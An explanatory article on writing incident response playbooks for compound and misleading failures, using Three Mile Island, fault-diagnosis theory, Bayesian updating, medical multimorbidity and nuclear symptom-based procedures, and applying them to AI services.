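# Incident response playbooks for compound or misleading AI failures

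## What incident playbooks are and how failures can mislead them

An incident playbook is a written plan for handling one type of problem in a running system. It sets out who takes part, who decides, and what they do. Nuclear plants, airlines, hospitals and companies that run large online services, including services built on AI models, use plans of this kind. O'Reilly's *Incident Response*, a chapter from Google's workbook on running reliable services, treats an incident as an urgent, unusual problem that needs several people or teams. For an AI service, that may be an outage, a chatbot that has begun to give wrong drug doses, or a software agent that deletes files nobody asked it to touch.

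A runbook is the step-by-step technical procedure inside a playbook. It specifies which graph to open, which command to run, what reading to expect, and where to go next. The terms are used loosely. Rees (2020), in *Why I Hate Our Playbooks*, treats them as synonyms, and Microsoft's papers call a runbook a troubleshooting guide. The distinction is useful because responders have two jobs. Managing an incident, in the workbook's terms, means coordinating the teams and keeping everyone informed, while resolving it means limiting the harm or restoring the service. A playbook covers both jobs, and a runbook covers only the second. A team can therefore manage an incident well, with clear roles and regular updates, while carrying out the wrong repair.

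The on-call engineer is usually the first person to open the runbook. If the problem spreads, an incident lead takes over the decisions and calls in people who know the suspect parts, such as those who serve the model, those who maintain its data sources, and a safety or policy specialist who can judge whether an answer is harmful. The lead also brings in someone to write to customers. Google advises teams to keep a clear line of command and defined roles, declare incidents early, and keep a working record of what they have tried. The record is important because every attempted fix changes the readings that the next person sees.

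Organisations write all this down beforehand because people under pressure improvise badly, or at least slowly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says its revised guidance on cybersecurity will help organisations reduce the number and impact of incidents. The *Introduction* to Google's book on site reliability engineering, the practice of having software engineers run large services, says that writing down best practices ahead of time gives "roughly a 3x improvement in MTTR" over "winging it". MTTR is mean time to repair, the average time a team takes to bring a system back to health.

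This is a practitioner's estimate. It comes from the vice president who founded Google's reliability teams, who introduces it in the chapter with "we have found" and gives no data, sample or method. It compares using a playbook with improvising, which is a low bar. The passage also praises the practised engineer who has a playbook, so some of the gain may come from the practice.

Even if Google's figure were exact, it could hide incidents that playbooks make worse, because an average over all incidents mostly reflects familiar ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every incident takes 60 minutes without a playbook. With one, 95 in 100 take 15 minutes, but the other five take 120 because the playbook misleads responders. The average falls to about 20 minutes, a threefold improvement, even though those five incidents take twice as long. Google's figure is consistent with this example,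 but also with playbooks helping in every incident. The same chapter says that no playbook replaces engineers who can think on their feet, and Rees warns that nobody can assume a playbook is complete.

### Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania did more than any other to change how engineers write emergency procedures. It began shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March, when the pumps feeding water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the water circulating through the reactor grew hotter and expanded, and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let the pressure out, and seconds later the reactor shut itself down. Up to this point, the plant had responded as it should.

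About thirteen seconds in, the pressure had dropped far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. When a light on the control panel went off, the operators thought the valve had shut. But the light showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, which was the command for it to close. The reactor lost cooling water through the open valve for the next two hours and 22 minutes. About 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, more than a third of all the water in the system.

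The trained crew did not see that the reactor was losing water because no instrument measured the water level in the vessel that held the core. The vessel had no such instrument because it was always full in normal operation, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. Operators instead judged the amount of water from the pressurizer, a tank connected to the same loop that keeps a cushion of steam at its top to control the pressure. They reasoned that if the pressurizer had enough water, the core was covered.

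That inference failed when a valve stuck open at the top of the pressurizer. The falling pressure allowed water elsewhere in the loop to boil. Steam takes up far more room than water, so the bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer, raising the level there while the total amount of water fell. One manager testified that he had never seen the level go so high while the pressure was low.

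The operators acted on the pressurizer's water level. Two minutes into the accident, the emergency pumps had started automatically and were forcing in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, an operator shut one pump down and throttled the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew then began to drain water from the system. They had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without the steam cushion pressure becomes hard to control and equipment may break. These steps were sensible for a system with too much water, but this one was running out of water. If the crew had left the pumps alone, the accident would have stayed minor. Instead, the core overheated and partly melted, though the NRC reports no detectable effect on anyone's health.

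A second fault was present from the start. Two valves on the emergency supply to the steam generators were closed when they should have been open, and a maintenance tag hid one of the two lights that showed this. The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. The reactor's water then heated and expanded again, which helped push the pressurizer level even higher. An operator found and opened the valves after eight minutes. The closure did not significantly affect the outcome, but it gave the crew a real fault to find and fix while the more serious one continued.

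The temperature of the drain pipe below the stuck valve could also have revealed the problem. It eventually reached 285°F. One of the plant's emergency procedures treated 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve, and another told operators to close a backup valve at 130°F. But one of the valves above the pipe leaked slightly, which had kept the pipe at around 198°F for some time. Because normal operation exceeded the 130°F threshold day after day, the crew had stopped treating it as a warning. They attributed the extra heat to the valve's brief, proper opening at the start. Someone eventually closed the backup valve at 6:22, either because a newcomer suggested it or because the crew could think of nothing else to try; the testimony conflicts.

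### From naming the event to following the symptoms

The procedures of the time were event-based, meaning that each one addressed a particular cause of trouble. In *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2016) points out that workers had to diagnose the accident before they knew which steps to take, and that even after a correct diagnosis the procedures gave them little help if the equipment those steps relied on was out of order. Three Mile Island shows a third weakness, which is that a correct diagnosis can become outdated. The crew correctly thought it was handling a stopped turbine and a reactor shutdown, but thirteen seconds later that diagnosis was incomplete.

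Operators following a symptom-based procedure act on the readings they observe, without having to identify the cause first. If pressure is falling and the water is close to boiling, they keep water flowing in, whether it is escaping through a stuck valve, a cracked pipe or some route that nobody has thought of. *NUREG-0737*, the regulator's action plan after the accident, appeared in 1980. *Emergency operating procedure maintenance*, a conference paper on four utilities, dates the industry's work on upgrading symptom-based procedures from that plan.

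Following symptoms rather than a diagnosis can also mislead operators. At Three Mile Island, the crew followed a symptom, the pressurizer level, and it led them to cut off the water. The level did not behave as their training and written guidance for small leaks had led them to expect, which NRC analysts list as a key mismatch. A symptom-based procedure built around that one gauge would have repeated the error with more authority. Protecting the reactor depends on choosing the right symptoms and, above all, reading several together. The high level and low pressure together did not fit a system with too much water.

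*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report by the firm Wood-Leaver and Associates, raised a version of this worry early on. It accepted that the new approach could work "in theory" but warned that quite different accidents may share the same symptoms, and that operators who watch a small set of symptoms may end up with an ambiguous diagnosis and an ineffective response. The firm proposed checking the guidance on paper before anyone relied on it. Analysts draw a tree of the ways an accident could unfold, mark what the operators would do at each branch, and look for branches where following the guidance would be a mistake.

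### Compound failures, misleading failures and masking

Three terms describe what went wrong that morning, and they carry over to software.

A *compound failure* is two or more faults that are active in the same period and whose effects mix. The stuck relief valve and the closed supply valves were a compound failure because both raised the pressurizer level. In an AI service, a new model version might get worse at arithmetic in the same week that a data fault feeds it old price lists. Customers would report only that their quotes are wrong.

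A *misleading failure* has the symptoms of a known failure, but that failure is not the cause or is only part of it. The rising level looked like an overfilled system. In an AI service, a coding assistant might start to cut its answers short just after a model release. This looks like a bad release, but the cause is that somebody lowered the length limit in a settings file.

*Masking* occurs when one fault, action or workaround hides the symptoms of another fault. The old leak masked the stuck valve because it had accustomed the crew to a hot drain pipe. Similarly, when an AI service automatically sends failed requests to a backup model, the error rate stays flat while the main model fails on one request in ten.

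Compound and misleading failures overlap, but either can occur without the other. Two simultaneous faults need not mislead anyone if each has its own plain symptom. A single fault can also be misleading on its own. The stuck valve alone would probably have deceived the crew, given how little the other fault, the closure, changed the outcome.

### Why AI services are exposed

Conventional software often fails in ways that machines can detect, such as a page that does not load, a request that takes ten seconds instead of one, or an error code from the server. An AI model can produce a wrong answer in fluent prose, at normal speed and with a success code, so the monitoring system cannot distinguish a false statement about a refund from a true one.

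Ordinary services can also look healthy while they are failing. Google engineers, writing in ACM Queue, criticise the habit of watching how many requests arrive per second. That graph keeps its regular daily curve through error rates of 0.1 to 3 percent, high latency and "intervals of bad results". Teams tend to build it first and then use it in place of better graphs. The problem is worse for an AI service, because bad results are the typical failure and often no instrument measures them directly. Teams infer the quality of answers from speed, traffic and error counts, much as the operators inferred the water level over the core from the level in a different tank.

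Failures can also mislead a playbook because the same complaint can have many causes. For example, a shop's assistant might tell customers they have 30 days to return goods when the limit is 14. A new version of the model may be more likely to guess. Someone may have edited the prompt, the standing instructions sent with each question, and dropped the line about returns. Retrieval, the step that looks up documents for the model, may be finding last year's policy. A cache, which stores earlier answers to save time, may be repeating one from before the policy changed. Hardware is the least likely cause here, but a faulty chip or a miscompiled calculation can corrupt the model's choice of words without causing a crash. Customers see the same wrong answer in every case, but each cause needs a different repair. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published postmortems of two incidents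 in which causes overlapped or responders misread them.

Trying to reproduce the complaint may also be inconclusive. In most services the model's output is partly random, so an engineer who repeats the customer's question may well get the right answer even though the fault remains.

The most common first step in a software runbook is to look for a recent change and undo it. Google's *Introduction* reports that roughly 70 percent of outages come from changes to a live system, so rollback, the return to an earlier version or setting, is a good first thing to try. But in an AI service, different teams may change the model, the prompt and the documents on separate schedules, so on any given day there is probably a recent change to blame, whether or not it caused the harm. Suppose the shop's engineers roll back the model at noon, and the stale answer happens to expire from the cache at 12:05.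 The complaints stop, so the engineers record the model as the cause and add a step to the runbook that will mislead the next team.

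## How several faults produce the symptoms of one

The shop's engineers blamed the model because of a coincidence in timing. Compound failures can also mislead responders in ways that recur, and a team that knows these patterns can check for them.

### Masking and mimicry

A health chatbot's new model version might begin to recommend wrong doses. An output filter, a separate check on finished answers, catches nearly all of them and sends a refusal instead. The dashboard shows a jump in refusals, and the runbook lists an over-strict filter as the usual cause. An engineer who then loosens the filter lets the wrong doses through to patients. The filter may also have been too strict, in which case loosening it fixes that fault but removes the only protection against the wrong doses.

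Masking also happens in medicine. The case report *Subacute Combined Degeneration Masking Spinal Stenosis* describes a man with a known vitamin B12 deficiency, which can damage the spinal cord. His doctors attributed his symptoms to the deficiency while the spinal canal in his neck was narrowing further. The report advises doctors to question a diagnosis when the patient does not improve with treatment as expected.

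Two faults can mask each other if they push the same measurement in opposite directions. If one makes some answers too long and another makes others too short, the average length may not change. *Validating methods for inferring co-occurring diseases*, a paper on simulated patient data, describes how a doctor may overlook a disease whose symptoms resemble another's, or rule out a disease that is present because another causes opposing symptoms.

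Two faults can also together produce the symptoms of a third fault that is not present. Suppose the runbook for a writing assistant lists slow answers and cut-off answers together as the sign of overloaded hardware. A new logging step slows answers on the website, and in the same week a faulty app update cuts off answers on phones. The team adds servers even though the hardware is not overloaded.

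Zhang (2026), in *A Computational Analysis of Diagnostic Misrecognition in Co-Occurring Primary Headache Disorders*, identified where the official classification of headaches allows two disorders together to look like a third. The motivating case is a patient with tension headaches that last for hours who then develops cluster headaches, which are short and one-sided, along with nausea. A doctor who combines these features may diagnose migraine. Zhang assigned each headache characteristic a prime number, represented each disorder as the product of its primes, then multiplied the disorders in pairs and checked which other disorders divided the result. This produced 72 pairings with an extra diagnosis, or 35 after excluding those caused by how the method encodes chronic migraine. The calculation shows which mistakes the written criteria permit, but not how many patients they affect. It also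 omits the criterion that a headache must not be attributable to another disorder, which a careful doctor would apply.

Zhang's general result is useful outside medicine. Two real disorders can produce a false third diagnosis only if their combined features meet all of its criteria. The remedy is to record which features occurred together in each attack, for instance by noting how long attacks with a given feature last rather than how long headaches last in general. The team with the slow writing assistant could likewise check whether any single answer was both slow and cut off. None was, which is evidence against overloaded hardware.

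A single category in a runbook may combine several faults that nobody has separated. Doctors described Fitzsimmons syndrome from four unrelated families as one inherited condition, with features including intellectual disability, short stature and a movement disorder of the legs. *Genome sequencing and implications for rare disorders* (Posey, 2019) recounts later work showing that one pair of twins with this diagnosis had two separate diseases, both already known. A team that writes a runbook page after one incident may similarly record two faults as a single type of failure.

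Timing and averaging can also make several faults look like one. For example, a model update on Monday might spoil an assistant's answers in Spanish, and the document index for German customers might go out of date on Wednesday. A graph of total complaints would rise in two steps, much as it would if a single bad release were reaching customers in stages. Separate graphs by language would show two problems with different starting times.

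The monitor may be one of the faulty parts. Many AI services use a second model to grade a sample of the answers. If that grader stops working, the dashboard may keep showing its last good score. If the main model then gets worse, complaints rise while the score stays steady, which looks like a change in the customers, perhaps a wave of unusual questions. A grader can also mark good answers as bad and lead engineers to roll back a model that was working.

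Responders' fixes can add new symptoms. Suppose a bad model version makes an assistant give wrong answers, and the team rolls back to the old one. But the prompt was rewritten for the new version and tells the model to look up orders in a format that the old version handles badly, so order look-ups begin to fail. The team now sees wrong answers from before the rollback and failed look-ups from after it, and may mistake them for one fault in the order database. A restart can mislead in a similar way, because it empties the cache, which sends every question to the model at once and slows the service as if it had too little hardware.

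### Conflict sets and hitting sets

In the 1980s, computer scientists worked out how to find the combinations of faults that are consistent with a given set of symptoms. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) starts from a description of how a system behaves when every part works, a list of its parts, and some observations. If the observations contradict the description, at least one part must be abnormal, and the problem is to find which ones.

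A *conflict set* is a set of parts that cannot all be working, given the observations. A *hitting set* contains at least one part from every conflict set. It is *minimal* if removing any part would leave it with no part from some conflict set. Reiter proved that the possible diagnoses of a system are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its conflict sets.

*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) illustrates the problem of compound failures with a small circuit of three multipliers and two adders. With the example's inputs, each multiplier should output 6. Adder 1 sums the outputs of multipliers 1 and 2, and adder 2 sums the outputs of multipliers 2 and 3, so both adders should output 12. Adder 2 does output 12, but adder 1 outputs 10.

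The reading of 10 gives the first conflict set: {adder 1, multiplier 1, multiplier 2}. If all three worked, the reading would be 12.

The correct reading at adder 2 gives another conflict set. Suppose adder 1 and multiplier 1 are both working. Then multiplier 1 supplies 6 of adder 1's 10, so multiplier 2 must be supplying 4. If multiplier 3 and adder 2 also work, adder 2 should read 4 + 6 = 10. It reads 12, so {adder 1, adder 2, multiplier 1, multiplier 3} is a conflict set.

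There are four minimal hitting sets:

- {adder 1}
- {multiplier 1}
- {multiplier 2, adder 2}
- {multiplier 2, multiplier 3}

In both pairs, one fault masks the other. Multiplier 2 produces 4, which should lower both totals to 10, but a second fault adds 2 back before the result leaves adder 2, so the two errors cancel and the reading there looks normal. De Kleer and Williams therefore do not take a reading that matches the prediction as proof that the parts behind it work. A faulty part may also produce correct output for the inputs it happens to receive. In an AI service, a correct answer to a test question does not prove that the model, the prompt and the index that produced it are free of faults.

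An engineer who assumes a single fault only has to look for parts that belong to every conflict set, which here are adder 1 and multiplier 1. This assumption rules out the pairs before anyone takes another measurement. According to de Kleer and Williams, all earlier troubleshooting methods of this kind relied on it.

The "Principle of Parsimony" in Reiter's theory excludes only diagnoses with a superfluous part, which is weaker than preferring a single cause. In Reiter's example of a faulty circuit for adding binary digits, one diagnosis names a single part and two others each name a pair. The principle allows the pairs because neither part of a pair would explain the readings alone. The theory also does not rule out further faults beyond those in a minimal set, meaning a diagnosis with no superfluous part. In the multiplier circuit, 27 of the 32 possible combinations of working and faulty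 parts remain consistent with the two readings. *Characterizing diagnoses and systems* (De Kleer, 1992) adds that the minimal sets do not always fully describe the valid diagnoses, because adding a faulty part to a valid diagnosis can make it invalid.

When responders allow for compound failures, the list of possible causes grows very quickly. If a system has n parts, there are n!/(k!(n−k)!) ways for exactly k of them to be faulty at once.

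| Parts that could fail | One fault | Two at once | Three at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 |

If any number of a system's n parts may be faulty, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of working and faulty parts, which is 32 for five parts and more than a million for 20. A runbook for a 20-part service with one page per fault would need 20 pages for single faults and another 190 for pairs. Writing out every combination in advance is impractical, so responders need a way to narrow the possibilities as they go.

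De Kleer and Williams narrow the possible explanations by choosing the measurement that should leave the least uncertainty. They measure uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each remaining explanation. Entropy is high when many explanations are about equally likely and low when one stands out. In the circuit, the best next step is to read the output of multiplier 1. A reading of 4 means that multiplier 1 is faulty. A reading of 6 leaves adder 1 and the two pairs as possible explanations. Reading this output is a discriminating test, a check whose result differs between the remaining explanations.

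Only part of the method carries over to an AI service. It needs an exact prediction of what each part should produce, and nobody can predict the wording of a chatbot's answer the way they can predict an output of 12. De Kleer and Williams also assume that taking a measurement does not disturb the system and that no part changes its behaviour over time. Caches, partly random output and repairs in progress break both assumptions. Responders can still ask which parts a symptom implicates, and count the monitor as one of the parts.

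### Partial recovery as evidence

Hitting sets give the possible explanations but not their probabilities. If every part in the circuit independently has a 1 percent chance of being faulty, then {adder 1} alone starts out 99 times as likely as {multiplier 2, adder 2}, so responders are right to begin with single faults. Deciding when to stop assuming a single fault is harder, and a worked example with invented numbers helps explain that decision.

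An AI service receives a surge of complaints, and the team considers two possible faults. The prior probability (the probability before anyone looks at the evidence) is 5 percent that the latest prompt release is bad and 3 percent that the cache is faulty. The two faults are independent, so the chance of both is 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.15 percent. The chance of a bad prompt alone is 0.05 × 0.97, or 4.85 percent, and the chance of a cache fault alone is 0.95 × 0.03, or 2.85 percent.

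A bad prompt alone would cause a surge of complaints with probability 0.8, a cache fault alone with probability 0.4, and both together with probability 0.88. The last figure is the chance that at least one of the two sets off complaints, or 1 − 0.2 × 0.6. For simplicity, this calculation assumes that nothing else causes a surge. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's prior by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then scales the products to add up to 100 percent. The products are 0.0388, 0.0114 and 0.00132, which give about 75 percent for the bad prompt alone, 22 percent for the cache fault alone and 3 percent for both.

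The team rolls back the prompt, and complaints fall only partway. If the prompt was the only fault, complaints should have nearly stopped, and if the cache was the only fault, they should not have changed. A partial fall would be unusual in either case, so the example gives it a probability of 0.05 in each. If both faults were active, the team should expect a partial fall, with a probability of 0.8.

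| Explanation | Prior | Probability of surge | After surge | Probability of partial recovery | After partial recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad prompt only | 4.85% | 0.80 | 75% | 0.05 | 54% |
| Cache fault only | 2.85% | 0.40 | 22% | 0.05 | 16% |
| Both | 0.15% | 0.88 | 3% | 0.80 | 30% |

The probability of a compound failure rises from 3 percent to 30 percent because partial recovery is 16 times as likely under two faults as under either fault alone. The rollback stopped the complaints caused by the prompt. Those that remain are a *residual symptom*, one that known causes and actions do not explain.

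A bad prompt on its own is still the most likely explanation, at 54 percent. To decide whether to check the cache, the team should add the probabilities of the two rows in which the cache is faulty. Their total has risen from 25 to 46 percent. The team is also less certain about the cause than it was before the rollback, since the entropy has risen from 0.93 to 1.42 bits. This is easy to miss because the rollback visibly helped.

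Other outcomes would have been more informative. Suppose complaints have a 90 percent chance of stopping entirely if the only fault is a bad prompt, 5 percent if it is a cache fault, and 10 percent if both are present. A full recovery would then have raised the probability of the prompt-only explanation to 98 percent and cut that of the compound failure to 0.4 percent.

The result depends heavily on how often a single fault still produces complaints after it is fixed. This may be common in an AI service, because long conversations may still contain bad answers from before the rollback, some servers may still be running the bad prompt, and customers may complain hours after the event. If a bad prompt alone led to partial recovery 30 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, the probability of a compound failure would be only 8 percent. Partial recovery is therefore strong evidence of a compound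 failure only if the team knows what a full recovery looks like and how long it takes.

The assumption of independence matters even more. It may not hold if the prompt and the cache settings go out in the same release, if a single traffic surge strains several parts at once, or if one fault causes another. Suppose the overall probabilities stay at 5 and 3 percent, but a bad prompt comes with a cache fault 30 percent of the time. The prior probability of both is then 1.5 percent, ten times as high as before. After the surge of complaints, the probability of the compound failure is 28 percent, and after the partial recovery it is 86 percent. When the faults were assumed to be independent, the same evidence left one fault as the best explanation. A similar effect occurs in genetics. *Methods to Improve Molecular Diagnosis in Genomic Cold Cases in Pediatric Neurology* cites work showing that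 people whose parents are related are considerably more likely to carry faults in more than one rare-disease gene.

### Occam's razor and Hickam's dictum

Doctors have long argued about how hard to look for a single cause. In medicine, Occam's razor means preferring one diagnosis to several when they explain the findings equally well. The counterargument is Hickam's dictum, that "a patient can have as many diseases as he damn well pleases", which Radiopaedia, a medical reference site, traces to the American physician John Hickam.

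Individual cases can illustrate either rule, to look for one cause or to look for several. *Not Everything Has a Single Diagnosis* describes a patient who had a collapsed lung, an inflamed pancreas and bleeding in the gut all at once. The patient was vomiting blood and had chest pain and trouble breathing, which together looked like Boerhaave syndrome, a tear in the gullet. By contrast, at least one nuclear crew in a simulator did well because it kept looking for a single explanation.

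MDedge's *As Populations Age, Occam's Razor Loses Its Diagnostic Edge* summarises *Hickam's Dictum* (Aberegg, Poole and Locke, 2024), which sorts multiple diagnoses into four kinds: a harmless condition found by accident, a condition the patient was already known to have, a disease causally linked to the main one, and an independent disease with its own symptoms. About 40 percent of the multiple diagnoses the researchers found in the literature were causally linked. They also read 220 case records published from 2017 to 2023 and found that the final diagnosis unified the case in every one.

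That last result is weaker evidence for Occam's razor than it seems. Journals publish cases that teach something, and a puzzle with one elegant answer makes a better lesson than two ordinary illnesses in the same week. A unifying diagnosis also differs from a single disease, as MDedge points out, because it may be a causal chain that runs through several. For example, if a bad release filled up the cache and the full cache then served stale answers, an engineer who traces the problem to the release still has two things to repair.

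The four kinds have close equivalents in software. An old, harmless misconfiguration that turns up during the search is like the condition found by accident, and a known bug the team has learned to live with is like the existing illness. Finding a second fault therefore does not show that it is causing the symptoms. At Three Mile Island, for example, the closed supply valves were a fault but made little difference to the outcome.

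The measured rate of multiple diagnoses varies widely by setting. Among patients whose genetic tests yield a diagnosis, Posey reports that at least 4 percent have two or more inherited diseases. *Methods to Improve Molecular Diagnosis* gives 4.9 percent of the diagnosed patients in a cohort of 7,374, and *Clinical and genetic spectrum of dual rare genetic diseases* gives a range of 1 to 7 percent of patients tested. The rate can be far higher in ordinary clinics, where the diseases are common. *Disease diagnosis in primary care in Uganda* found more than one diagnosis in 35.1 percent of outpatient visits with a diagnosis (63,414 of 180,492). Nearly half of the malaria diagnoses were accompanied by another diagnosis.

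Common illnesses can coincide without a shared cause. *Synchronous presentation of acute cholecystitis and acute appendicitis* argues that inflammation of the gallbladder and inflammation of the appendix are so common in the United States that a few patients should have both at once every year. Faults in a large online service can coincide in the same way. If each of 20 parts independently has a fault 3 percent of the time, then when a particular part is faulty, there is a 44 percent chance that at least one other part is too. Most of those other faults will be unrelated to the complaint being investigated, but an engineer looking for its cause can still find them.

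The genetic studies also support the reasoning about residual symptoms. Posey reports multiple diagnoses in 32 percent of cases where the patient's symptoms seemed to go beyond what doctors knew of the disease, compared with at least 4 percent of cases in general. Figures like this can come from very small samples. In one study described in *Methods to Improve Molecular Diagnosis*, six of 19 such families had multiple diagnoses. Still, Bayes' rule predicts a difference in this direction, since two causes are rare in general but much more likely when one cause doesn't account for all the symptoms.

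Doctors seem to favor a single cause more than the evidence warrants. Hausmann, Kiesel and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity for multimorbidity*, showed 74 Swiss physicians short films in which an actor played patients with either one disease or two. The physicians did not know that the study was about multiple diseases. They diagnosed only one disease in 71 percent of the two-disease cases, but diagnosed a second disease in only 7 percent of the one-disease cases. The scoring was lenient in that a physician who confidently named two wrong diseases still got credit for recognizing that there were two.

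The experiment's conditions probably made the results worse. Each case lasted about a minute and a half, and the physicians could not examine the patient or ask questions. A doctor who suspected the second disease but gave it a 50 percent probability got no credit, because the researchers required 55 percent. In a real clinic, that doctor might have ordered a test. The experiment therefore measured first impressions, before the doctors could gather more evidence. Initially suspecting only one disease does little harm if the doctor later revises that view, but it does more if it becomes fixation, which means keeping an explanation despite later evidence against it.

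These medical rates don't measure how often AI services suffer compound failures. Incident databases could supply a figure, but only if engineers record multiple causes where they exist. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) draws on Microsoft's database, which records each incident's root cause, mitigation steps, severity and discussion among engineers. The study concentrated on severe incidents with detailed descriptions of the root cause. This is a sensible way to study typical failures, but it could skew a count of compound failures in either direction. Two faults together may make an incident more severe, and so more likely to enter the sample. They may also leave engineers with a muddled account of the cause, which would keep the incident out.

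A team can estimate its own rate more directly by reviewing past incidents in which the first repair helped but some complaints remained, and counting how many had another active fault. That count would also supply the figure that the prompt and cache example depends on most, the share of lone faults that leave complaints behind after a correct repair.

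## How a symptom-based procedure chooses the response

Nobody can write a runbook page for every combination of faults in a large system. After Three Mile Island, nuclear engineers worked around this by listing the few things a reactor must keep doing, whatever has gone wrong. Operators still try to identify the accident and follow the procedure for it. Meanwhile, they check each item on the list, and if one is seriously threatened, they leave the procedure and deal with that first.

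*Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* (1985) explains this arrangement for a plant in Alabama. The plant's recovery procedures depend partly on a diagnosis. It also has function-restoring steps, which protect something the reactor must keep doing and don't depend on a diagnosis. Engineers added these steps for compound failures, in which several events or failures go beyond what the recovery procedures cover.

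### The parts of an emergency procedure

Entry conditions determine when operators open a procedure. At Farley, they open the first one after a reactor trip, which is a rapid shutdown, or a safety injection, in which emergency pumps force water into the reactor. They don't need a theory about the cause to open it. They check that the automatic equipment is working, because it is the first means of correcting any problem, and then do a short series of checks to identify the accident.

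Each step in these procedures has two columns. The left column gives an action or check and its expected result. The right column, headed "response not obtained", gives the alternative. In a simplified example, operators check that more than 377 gallons of water a minute are flowing to the steam generators. If so, they go to the next step on the left. If not, they move to the right column and try to start pumps or open valves by hand. If the alternative also fails, the usual rule is to continue to the next step on the left unless the right column directs them elsewhere, so that one broken pump does not halt the response.

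The right column is most useful when there is more than one fault. It makes the procedure's writer consider, at each step, what happens if the equipment does not respond.

A transition is an instruction to leave one procedure for another. From the first procedure, operators might go to one for a leak in the reactor's cooling loop or one for a ruptured steam generator tube. A wrong transition can be serious because every later step may be meant for a different accident.

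A reading may change after operators have passed the step that tells them to check it. The fold-out page therefore lists conditions that apply throughout a procedure, such as the readings at which operators must start the emergency pumps. If one of these conditions occurs, they act on it whichever step they have reached.

### Monitoring the critical safety functions

Three physical barriers keep radioactive material away from the public: the fuel with its metal cladding, the pipes and vessel that hold the reactor's water, and the containment building. The Farley system protects them by monitoring six critical safety functions, in this order of priority:

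| Function | What must remain true | Main readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subcriticality | The nuclear chain reaction stays shut down | Nuclear power and how fast it is changing |
| 2. Core cooling | Enough water removes heat from the fuel | Temperature where water leaves the core, and pressure |
| 3. Heat sink | The steam generators carry heat away | Their water level and pressure, and the flow of water to them |
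| 4. Integrity | The cooling loop does not crack or burst | Pressure and water temperature |
| 5. Containment | The building keeps radioactive material in | Pressure, radiation and water level inside it |
| 6. Inventory | The amount of reactor water stays within normal limits | Pressurizer level and temperature at the top of the vessel |

Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, describes the order as based on each barrier's distance from the core. Subcriticality comes first because engineers sized the emergency cooling for the heat that fuel gives off after a shutdown, which is at most a few percent of normal power. Inventory comes last because a dangerous shortage of water should already appear under core cooling. The pressurizer level reading, which misled the crew at Three Mile Island, appears only in this last group.

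For each function, operators work through a status tree, a short chain of yes-or-no checks that ends in one of four colours. Green means the function is satisfied. Yellow means it is not fully satisfied, and operators may decide whether to act. Orange means the function is under severe challenge and requires prompt action, and red means it is in jeopardy and requires immediate action.

When operators reach a red result, they stop the recovery procedure and start the matching function-restoring procedure. When they reach an orange result, they first finish checking the other trees in case one is red. They deal with every red before any orange, and follow the order of the functions when results have the same colour. For example, a red for containment comes before an orange for core cooling, but after a red for core cooling. If a more urgent problem appears while they are restoring a function,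 they switch to that problem.

### Following one reading through the trees

Suppose a Farley reactor has shut down and the crew is using the procedure for a small leak in the cooling loop. An operator starts checking the status trees. The chain reaction has stopped and nuclear power is falling normally, so subcriticality is green. Water leaving the core is more than 23°F below its boiling point, so core cooling is green too.

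The operator then checks whether at least one steam generator has a water level above 6 percent on its gauge. The highest reading is 4 percent. Next, the operator checks whether the total flow of water to the steam generators exceeds 377 gallons a minute, which would be enough to restore the level. The flow is 250, so the result is red. The crew stops following the leak procedure and opens FRP-H.1, the procedure for a lost heat sink. The crew tries to restore the flow. If that fails, they try to remove the heat another way, for instance by releasing hot water from the reactor's loop while pumping cold water in.

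If the flow had been 400 gallons a minute, the same 4 percent would have given yellow, and the crew could have continued working on the leak. The required level also depends on how much operators can trust the gauge. When an accident creates harsh conditions inside the containment building, the threshold rises from 6 to 34 percent, so a reading of 20 percent would no longer be enough.

The core-cooling tree also allows for faulty instruments. Operators declare a red result only when at least five temperature sensors read above 1,200°F, because one or two may be reading too high. A bad sensor is therefore less likely to lead them to take drastic action.

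### Acting without the right diagnosis

The crew in this example may be wrong about the leak. The steam generators may be short of water because a pump has failed, a valve is closed, a pipe has broken, or several of these have happened together. In every case, the crew needs to get water into the generators or remove heat some other way. Operators at Farley have only six functions to check, however many combinations of faults are possible.

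The procedure works only if its list of functions is complete. *Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* says that plants can name or divide their functions differently, as long as the list covers every process the barriers depend on. The readings must also reflect the state of the functions. If a gauge has an error that its threshold does not allow for, operators may see green while the function is failing.

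Even with a complete list and good gauges, restoring a function may leave the fault in place. A steam generator with a ruptured tube still counts towards the heat sink if it holds enough water, even while radioactive water leaks out of the reactor's loop through the rupture. If a large pipe in the loop breaks completely, one barrier is lost for good, yet all six functions can still be satisfied. The crew then concentrates on protecting the remaining barriers. Similarly, if an AI team switches to an older model while a data fault continues, customers may get good answers for now, but the fault could later affect the older model too.

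Two functions may also need opposite actions. To cool an overheating core, operators may have to lower the pressure in the steam generators quickly. This rapidly cools the reactor vessel, which radiation has made brittle, and the stress could crack it while it is under pressure. The crew deals with core cooling first if both core cooling and vessel integrity are red, but with integrity first if it is red and core cooling is orange. Engineers chose these priorities in advance so operators do not have to choose in a crisis, but a fixed order may not suit every accident.

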